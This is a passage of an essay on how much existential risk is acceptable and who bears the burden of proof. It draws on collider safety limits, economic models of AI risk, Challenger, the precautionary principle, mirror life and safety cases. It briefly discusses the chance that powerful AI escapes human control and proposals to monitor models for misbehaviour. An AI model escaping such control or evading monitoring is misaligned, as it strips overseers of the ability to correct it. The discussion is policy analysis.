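The result depends heavily on which rule you start from. HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people allows 0.01 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by a world population of 6 billion gives an acceptable extinction risk of about 1 in 600 billion a year, some 2,000 times higher than Kent's figure. A limit on each person's own risk would be laxer still. A technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the world each year would just meet HSE's limit for members of the public, even though it would cause an expected 600,000 deaths a year. Kent's rule also compares RHIC with a single waste site, although a country tolerates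 many such sites at once.

Kent's argument about 120 certain deaths is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any regulator's number. It also addresses the complaint that he ignores the benefits of physics, since people who would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 people already know that it does useful research. Kent concedes that the complaint has more force against the limit of 1 in 10¹⁵. A collider might have a greater chance than that of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and a full accounting would have to include that chance.

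### How much risk could growth justify?

Advanced AI could bring much larger benefits than a collider. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones works out how much existential risk those benefits could justify. He starts with an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1%. Society has to decide how long to run the AI.

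Another year is worthwhile as long as

1% × v < 10%

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss and the right side is the gain. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists value a year of an American's life at around $250,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable to them and extra money matters less, so v rises. Society should stop when it reaches 10.

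How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Then v rises slowly, and society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much, and society should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. But if the AI's risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never switch it on in either case, because running it is worthwhile only while v is below 5, and v is already 6.

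Jones then considers a single decision to adopt AI or do without it forever, where all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. These are the highest risks that his model accepts:

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
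| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, so even infinite wealth justifies only a slightly higher existential risk than fast growth does. In the model, the value of longer lives has no such limit. Extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life, so a large enough cut in ordinary mortality can make up for a large chance of extinction.

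Jones's model counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. In an essay that extends the model, Houlden (2024) added a choice to pause. He later found that an error in his code had produced solutions that were not the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

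### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) centres on the prospect of longer lives. He considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore thinks building one is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette.

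In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the AI kills everybody at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. Most of that tolerance comes from the 1,400. If AI gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the same formula would put the limit at one in three.

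Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He allows for this by using a curve from health economics that makes later years of life worth less than earlier ones. The curve is gentle, and it lowers the limit from the simple formula only from 97% to about 93%.

He then lets society wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose their work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under his formula, without discounting later years, society should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about one person in 40 would die during the year, and the two effects roughly cancel. Society should wait about nine years if the risk starts at 50% and launch immediately if it starts at 10%.

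Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

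In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally want AI sooner than younger people do, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Other critics asked why the paper focuses so much on people who already exist. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this standpoint is the correct one, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

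### Counting future generations

The acceptable risk is far lower if future people count. Kent assumes that Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years, each living for a century, or 10¹⁷ lives in total. Including them lowers his limit from 1 in 10¹⁵ a year to 1 in 10²² a year. Kent sees no good reason to value a stranger alive today above one born in the future, and the radiation board also required that future people be protected at least as well as the living.

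Counting future lives weakens the case for developing AI quickly. About 62 million people die each year, so delaying AI by a year would lose at most that many lives. If only the 8 billion people now alive matter, the delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If 10¹⁷ future lives are also at stake, a reduction of less than one in a billion is enough. Bostrom similarly showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

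Jones's model seems to contradict this. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as that weight increases. But when AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because Jones's planner values the extra years that all later generations would live. Even with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan would double the population, and a utilitarian who did not discount the future would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction for that.

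The contradiction disappears if society can wait. Jones's planner has to adopt AI now or never, so refusing the risk means every future generation goes without longer lives. A planner who could adopt it 50 years later at a much lower risk would lose only 50 of a billion years of benefits.

Caring about the future does not justify waiting forever, because other dangers can also end the world. Suppose the chance that they do so is 1 in 1,000 each year, and AI would remove them. If research again cuts AI's risk by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until that risk falls to about 1%, when a year's research removes about as much danger as a year's delay adds. If the chance from other dangers is 1 in 200 a year, waiting is worthwhile only until AI's risk falls to about 5%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could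 be a rational gamble for humanity. Because every alternative is also dangerous, even people who value future generations could accept such a gamble, which makes this the most persuasive case for accepting a substantial existential risk. But it needs good evidence about the other dangers, and about whether AI would remove them or make them worse.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

De Rújula's objection to multiplying becomes more plausible as the numbers become more extreme. If extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of it counts as 100 deaths. A stranger who threatens to end the world unless you give him your wallet is almost certainly lying, but nobody could show that the chance he is telling the truth is below 1 in 10¹⁵. At that chance, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and some conclude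 that expected value is a bad guide when a decision depends on a minute chance of an enormous outcome. Such estimates can also support either side of a decision, as with Kent's collider, which might lead to a discovery of immense value.

If you ignore every probability below some cut-off, the verdict depends on how you divide up the risk. RHIC's limit of 2 in 100 million covers about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, which works out to at most a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of disaster per collision. A laboratory that ignored chances below 1 in 10¹⁵ could ignore each collision separately and keep running the machine until disaster was likely. Judging the whole programme at once avoids this, but someone then has to decide whether the programme includes the next collider.

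A developer whose technology may have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe can't use these doubts to dismiss the risk. People who reject Pascal's mugging refuse to act on minuscule probabilities, but they still wear seat belts because a car crash is much more likely.

### Thresholds for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, has proposed a numerical limit on the acceptable risk of extinction. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he takes 1 in 10 million per year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction is worse, he puts its limit between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that in his December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head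 of OpenAI, he settled on about 1 in 100 million a year. He also said that the risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

Neither justification is very strong. The comparison with a meltdown treats extinction as only 10 to 100 times worse, although it would kill 800,000 times as many people as a meltdown that killed 10,000. The result also depends on the starting figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core, which Russell's reasoning would turn into 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million for extinction.

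Kent had already discussed the comparison with asteroids, which some people at Brookhaven and CERN had considered using to defend RHIC. He put the natural risk of extinction from a large asteroid at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year, the same range as Russell's. But he doubted that an unavoidable risk could excuse an avoidable one, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

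Engels and colleagues, who include Max Tegmark, also propose that developers estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. They named it after Arthur Compton, whose wartime limit they give as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure that Pearl Buck reported. Estimating the constant doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, so a company could publish its figure and still need someone else to decide whether it was low enough.

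Company heads' estimates are far above Russell's limit. Whitworth reports 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. These figures are second-hand, have no stated time period, and refer to catastrophic harm, which may include disasters that people survive. Russell says he does not know where such numbers come from, except that they are people's best guesses. If Pichai's 10% were a chance of extinction spread evenly over 20 years, it would be about 0.5% a year, or 500,000 times Russell's limit. Even if that estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be 500 times the limit.

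The same 10% would pass some of the economic tests easily. The proposals differ so much that better estimates of the risk would not settle the argument:

| Argument | Highest chance of extinction it allows | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, ignoring future people | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year |
| Russell | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million a year | 8 to 80 a year |
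| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9%, once | 390 million |
| Jones, the same with life expectancy doubled | 29%, once | 2.3 billion |
| Bostrom, launch now or never | 97%, once | 7.8 billion |

### Who could accept the risk?

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to surgery, but a patient decides only about her own operation. If she declines, the surgeon can still treat other patients. A superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including people who had refused the risk. Russell asks what gives anyone the right to take that risk "without asking us".

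People asked whether a risk is acceptable would disagree even if they all accepted the same estimate of it. Bostrom expects people who are old, ill, poor or miserable to want AI sooner, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Jones's model gives a similar result for people with lower incomes. If AI brings 10% growth at a 2% yearly risk and γ is 2, the average American should refuse it. Someone who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5 instead of 6, and should want to switch it on.

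A rule requiring everyone's consent would therefore forbid any such technology. Supporters of the technology can reply that people who die waiting for a cure never consented to the delay. But most people see a difference between killing someone and failing to invent a cure in time, and a government can end a delay that turns out to be a mistake. This last point is weaker if Bostrom is right that a pause might become permanent.

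At present, AI companies largely make the decision, but they have a weak claim to make it. They expect to profit from going ahead, and Binder found that selfish actors who value their own survival should still take larger gambles than would be best for humanity. The companies may also feel unable to stop, and if they continue for that reason, they have not accepted the risk on anyone else's behalf. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to disarm, but that if one company stopped alone, competitors would overtake it and its investors would remove its chief executive.

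Russell told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Kent made a similar proposal for physics, where the limit had depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory chose to consult. He wanted people to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part. An elected government has a better claim to set these limits than a company or a laboratory, as Parliament did when it weighed the benefits of nuclear power. But a government represents only its own citizens, and most of the people it would put at risk live elsewhere. An agreement among nearly all governments would come closer to representing everyone alive, though many governments do not represent their own people well.

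People who are not yet born cannot vote on a risk or consent to it, so the most anyone can do is act as their trustee, as parents do when they agree to surgery for a baby. Parents may accept a serious risk if the operation is for the baby's benefit and waiting would be worse. A trustee for future generations would seldom be in that position with AI, because people born in 200 years lose almost nothing if it arrives 50 years late. The trustee could accept a risk on their behalf only if waiting longer would put their existence in greater danger.

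## Who has to prove what when evidence runs short?

Anyone who accepts a risk on other people's behalf may have to do so without knowing how large it is. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, because that side must supply the evidence and loses the argument without it.

A regulator can mistakenly permit a dangerous technology or forbid a safe one. When there is too little evidence to tell whether a technology is safe, the decision depends on who has to prove their case. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the US Food and Drug Administration, had no proof that the drug was dangerous. But American law required the company to show that it was safe, and she found its evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked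 thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies in countries that had allowed it. Requiring proof of safety also delays good drugs, and the patients who die waiting for them are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad drug.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price uses two examples from Heather Douglas to show that the right default depends on which mistake is worse. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients so that they miss very few real ones. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution, which lets some guilty people go so that very few innocent people are convicted.

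### The night before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would launch the next morning after a night below freezing. They feared the cold would stop the rockets' O-rings from sealing. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers six months earlier that the seals could cause a fatal catastrophe. As Price recounts, the engineers argued against launching for hours, and Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. On a conference call, NASA's George Hardy said he was "appalled", and Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

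At a normal flight review, contractors had to show that their hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the accident that this time the engineers had to prove, beyond a shadow of a doubt, that it was not safe to launch. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president who changed his mind that night, testified that they had tried to find a way to prove the motor would not work but could not.

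Their evidence was mixed. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, had some of the worst seal damage, but hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F. The commission later counted every flight and found seal damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above and on all three colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 58. Nobody set out the figures this way on the night. That result would have been a good reason to wait if NASA had to show that flying was safe, but it would not have proved that flying was unsafe.

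Mulloy had some cause to complain, because Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit the day before a launch. But waiting for warmer weather would have delayed the launch by only a few days, while going ahead risked seven lives and an orbiter.

### When should people heed a warning?

Suppose a warning has a probability p of being right. Ignoring it if it is right costs H, and heeding it if it is wrong costs C. Heeding it has the lower expected cost when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

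p > C / (C + H)

If losing Challenger was 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, NASA should have heeded any warning with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Price calls this idea "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. He thinks people can worry about both. He objects that the journal dismissed a danger that some of the field's leading scientists took seriously, even though it lacked their expertise. In his view, anyone who wants to set such a danger aside must be extremely sure and must allow for the chance of being mistaken. As a crude upper bound on an acceptable risk from AI, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial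 aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so it is unclear whether that limit would apply to each model, each year or the whole technology.

Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if the imagined catastrophe were large enough, a problem familiar from Pascal's mugging. He replies that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

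He pays less attention to C, the loss from heeding a false alarm. Investigating a warning takes few resources, so the bar for doing that should be very low. Giving up a technology that might cure many diseases is a far greater loss. If that loss would be a tenth as bad as the feared disaster, the formula supports giving the technology up only when the warning has at least a 9% chance of being right. A warning less likely to be right than that can still be worth investigating seriously.

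At such a hearing, people should ask how the disaster would happen. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors are long-standing sceptics of environmental doom, calls for close scrutiny of the supposed pathways to catastrophe and the mathematics behind the probabilities. That is sensible, but a danger can be real even when nobody can describe its pathway in detail. Companies withdrew thalidomide almost fifty years before anyone knew which protein it acts on to damage embryos.

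### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties deal with missing evidence through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This is a weak form, because a government can comply with it and still do nothing if it has a different reason.

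In January 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and adopted a stronger form of the precautionary principle. They wrote that if an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponents should bear the burden of proof.

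The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option carries some risk, so a rule against unproven risks forbids all of them, including doing nothing. It would forbid nuclear power because a reactor might melt down, and also the coal plants that might replace the reactors. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He considers the weak form sensible but close to a truism.

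In *Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle* (2002), Per Sandin, Hansson and colleagues had already answered a version of this objection. They argued that people should apply the principle to precautions as well, so banning a pesticide is not cautious if the ban could cause a famine. They also pointed out that users of the principle can require a minimum of evidence, so that mere fear does not trigger it. Deciding whether to use a product should not require the same proof as deciding whether its harm is scientifically established. Hansson's own example is an additive in baby food that may harm children's brains. The evidence could be too weak for a scientist to call the harm established, yet strong enough for a parent or regulator to decide against using the additive.

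The philosopher Daniel Steel gave a more systematic reply to the charge that the precautionary principle is incoherent in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that anyone using the principle has to specify how serious the harm is, how strong the evidence must be and which precaution to take. The resulting rule must not forbid the precaution it recommends. For example, a rule against any power source that might kill a thousand people would forbid both coal and nuclear power, so it could not recommend switching from one to the other. A rule against sources that will probably kill a thousand people would forbid coal, whose smoke reliably kills, but could permit a well-run reactor. If several precautions pass this test, Steel prefers the least costly. Two people can still apply the principle consistently and reach opposite verdicts if they choose different standards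 of evidence.

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and colleagues reserve the strong form of the principle for risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. People survive most mistakes and can weigh them against benefits, but they cannot recover from ruin. If humanity adopts 200 technologies, each with an independent 1% chance of causing ruin, its chance of surviving them all is only 13%. They therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who introduces such a risk. They exempt nuclear power at its present scale because its accidents are local.

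Most of Sunstein's examples against the precautionary principle no longer apply if it is limited to ruin, and Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. But people still need to decide which technologies could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops, which many biologists think have no plausible way of causing it. Their rule also doesn't determine what to do when both options could end in ruin, for example if advanced AI might kill everyone but might instead prevent extinction from another cause.

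### A pause that ended

Biologists once placed the burden of proof on themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974, with no evidence that anyone had been harmed, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of work: giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and adding DNA from animal viruses.

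About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with safeguards matched to the estimated danger. Laboratories would use stricter physical barriers for riskier experiments and work with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The most dangerous experiments would remain on hold. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years as evidence accumulated. In one test, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

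The pause held back little research because it was short and covered only some experiments, and researchers could gather evidence in small, contained steps. Critics complained that the scientists had mostly regulated themselves and had left biological weapons and ethics off the agenda. The experiments might have been harmless without the pause, so its success doesn't show that it was necessary.

### Colliders in court

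Opponents of CERN's Large Hadron Collider had to persuade a judge to stop it. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii in 2008 to halt it until the US government had reviewed the danger. The court ruled that it lacked jurisdiction because the American contribution to the collider was too small, and dismissed the case. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because the US government did not control the collider, so neither court had to decide whether it was safe.

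Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a separate complaint in 2010. It held that the complainant had not coherently explained how the experiments could destroy the Earth, and that general distrust of physics was not enough. She had to show at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the harm, however great the harm she feared. This requirement is stricter than Price's slogan might suggest, although it is still easy to meet.

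Courts have the power to stop dangerous activities. Johnson cites a 1946 case about a coal mine that threatened to undermine a railway line, in which American judges wrote that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But he thinks judges cannot assess frontier physics in the usual way, by weighing expert testimony about probabilities. Nearly all the experts have some connection to the experiment. The safety argument may also depend on physics the experiment is meant to test. The LHC, for example, might have been the first machine to show whether small black holes evaporate.

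Johnson therefore suggests that judges examine the people making the safety argument. A judge could ask who employs them, what their careers depend on and how their colleagues treat dissent. She could also ask how complicated the argument is, because bias can affect each additional assumption. Johnson finds reasons to be sceptical of CERN on these tests. A senior CERN official told *The New Yorker* that staff had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. John Ellis, who worked on CERN's safety review, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion".

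Johnson also suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiment with what they say elsewhere. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall wrote that the financial crisis happened because experts ignored unlikely events, and that experts have conflicts of interest. Yet she was confident that the LHC's risk was negligible, and admitted that she didn't quite know how to reconcile the two views.

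These methods help a judge decide how far to trust a safety assessment, but a biased person can still be right. Ellis may have called the reviews a foregone conclusion because he thought cosmic rays had already settled the question, and Randall could reply that physicists understand particles better than bankers understood mortgages. Almost any large experiment also involves insiders and complicated arguments. A judge who distrusts the assessment still needs a default, and Johnson does not specify how much distrust would justify stopping a machine.

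### Mirror life

The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms use left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems could not recognise it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread without natural enemies. Some of the scientists had hoped to make mirror cells, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards one.

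The group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the whole burden of proof on anyone who wants to make one. Unlike the organisms in the tumour-virus experiments, a mirror bacterium might be impossible to bring back under control after a single escape, and the group did not trust engineered safeguards to contain it.

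Waiting also sacrifices little. The scientists estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without a living mirror cell. Researchers can also safely test part of the danger, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror proteins.

Deciding which earlier steps to forbid is harder. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would make mirror drugs cheaper but would also bring a mirror cell closer. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China works on mirror molecules, has argued against halting research at this stage. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee issued a nonbinding recommendation for a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

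### Prohibiting or gating superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. As with mirror life, the default is not to build it, but people disagree more about what would be lost by waiting, because supporters expect superintelligence to cure diseases and make people rich. The signatories did not say who would decide that a consensus existed, or how scientists could reach one without building systems close to those the ban would cover.

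Some politicians want a ban with no provision for lifting it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. The same month, campaigner Andrea Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

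OpenAI's leaders would put the burden of proof on developers. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the law should require developers to monitor their models for misbehaviour and demonstrate effective safeguards. On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that does what people intend, might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding.

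They want to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower scores mean better predictions. For the first limit, they suggest that developers show they can still monitor what their models do. The Greek technology site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without its perplexity falling to the agreed limit. Outsiders also cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published.

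Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Altman described it as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). But without an outside judge, a company would decide for itself whether it had met its burden of proof, under the same pressure to proceed that Thiokol's managers felt.

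In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Under his plan, regulators could stop a company from training or releasing a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

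Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, told TechCrunch that these waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to AI that improves itself without human help. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. He said the one federal bill the company had supported did none of what Amodei described.

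In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Alek Westover (2026) argues against a rule that would require a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if it fails. He says nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so the rule would amount to a ban if auditors applied it strictly. He expects, however, that auditors under heavy commercial pressure would accept weak arguments, and that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". He adds that a company could do harm without deploying anything, for example if thieves stole its research, and that waiting until a model is nearly dangerous leaves little room for error.

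## What does an engineering safety case have to show?

AI policy took the idea of a safety case, or audited safety argument, from nuclear power, oil and defence, where companies have long had to produce one before operating dangerous equipment. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The ministry's guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), separates the case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the report that summarises it.

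Besides test results, a safety case needs an explanation of why those results show that the system is safe. The definition also ties safety to a particular use and place, so an aircraft that is safe for patrols over the sea may need a new argument before it refuels in mid-air over a desert.

### From reactors to oil platforms

The safety case formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). An Act of that year required every nuclear plant to have a licence. A standard licence condition obliges the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case, as the safety regulator Peter Wilkinson explains in *Safety Cases* (2002). The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. Several tonnes of cyclohexane had escaped from a badly modified plant. From 1984, companies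 with large stocks of dangerous chemicals had to write a report on how a major accident could happen and what they were doing to prevent it.

The offshore oil industry had no such duty. On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped through the loosely sealed opening and exploded. The platform's fire walls could hold back a fire but not an explosion, and staff had switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers. Nearby platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the blaze because their managers did not think they had the authority to stop. Rescuers could not reach the accommodation block, where many of the 167 people who died had gathered to wait for help.

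Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Parliament's regulations followed in 1992.

### Goals and rules

A government can tell companies exactly what to do, or it can set a goal and let them work out how to reach it. Wilkinson compares two British laws. The Power Press Regulations 1965 barred anyone from using a press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device. The Factories Act 1961 required dangerous parts of machinery to be "securely fenced", but left each factory to decide which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

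An inspector can easily check whether a factory has followed a rule, and rules work well where long experience has shown what goes wrong. Goals suit equipment that varies from site to site or changes faster than officials can write rules for it. A safety case combines goals and rules. The operator sets out how it will control each danger, and Wilkinson says that once the regulator has accepted the case, it is an offence to run the plant in any other way.

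Rules also rest on an argument. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, John Rushby suggests that a committee writing a standard is in effect building a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, but that it generally doesn't record the argument. An engineer with an unusual design therefore can't check whether the reasons behind a rule still apply.

But judging an argument takes more skill than checking a rule. In *NYTimes*, an email discussion of a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) described a European regulator who accepted companies' probability calculations because their systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how his staff could know whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. She also reported that Britain had about one inspector for every offshore rig, while Norway had about 100 inspectors, all with a master's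 degree or equivalent training, for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 for 3,500. She predicted that a safety case regime there would leave the industry without adequate oversight.

### A safety case for a pressure vessel

An invented example shows what goes into a safety case. A chemical works wants to install a steel vessel that stores natural gas at up to 20 times atmospheric pressure. A compressor fills it, and an electronic controller stops the compressor when the vessel is full.

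The company first states the scope. The case covers the vessel, its pipes and its controls when trained staff operate them outdoors at this one site, using gas from this one supplier. If the company changes supplier, it must check the case again before relying on it.

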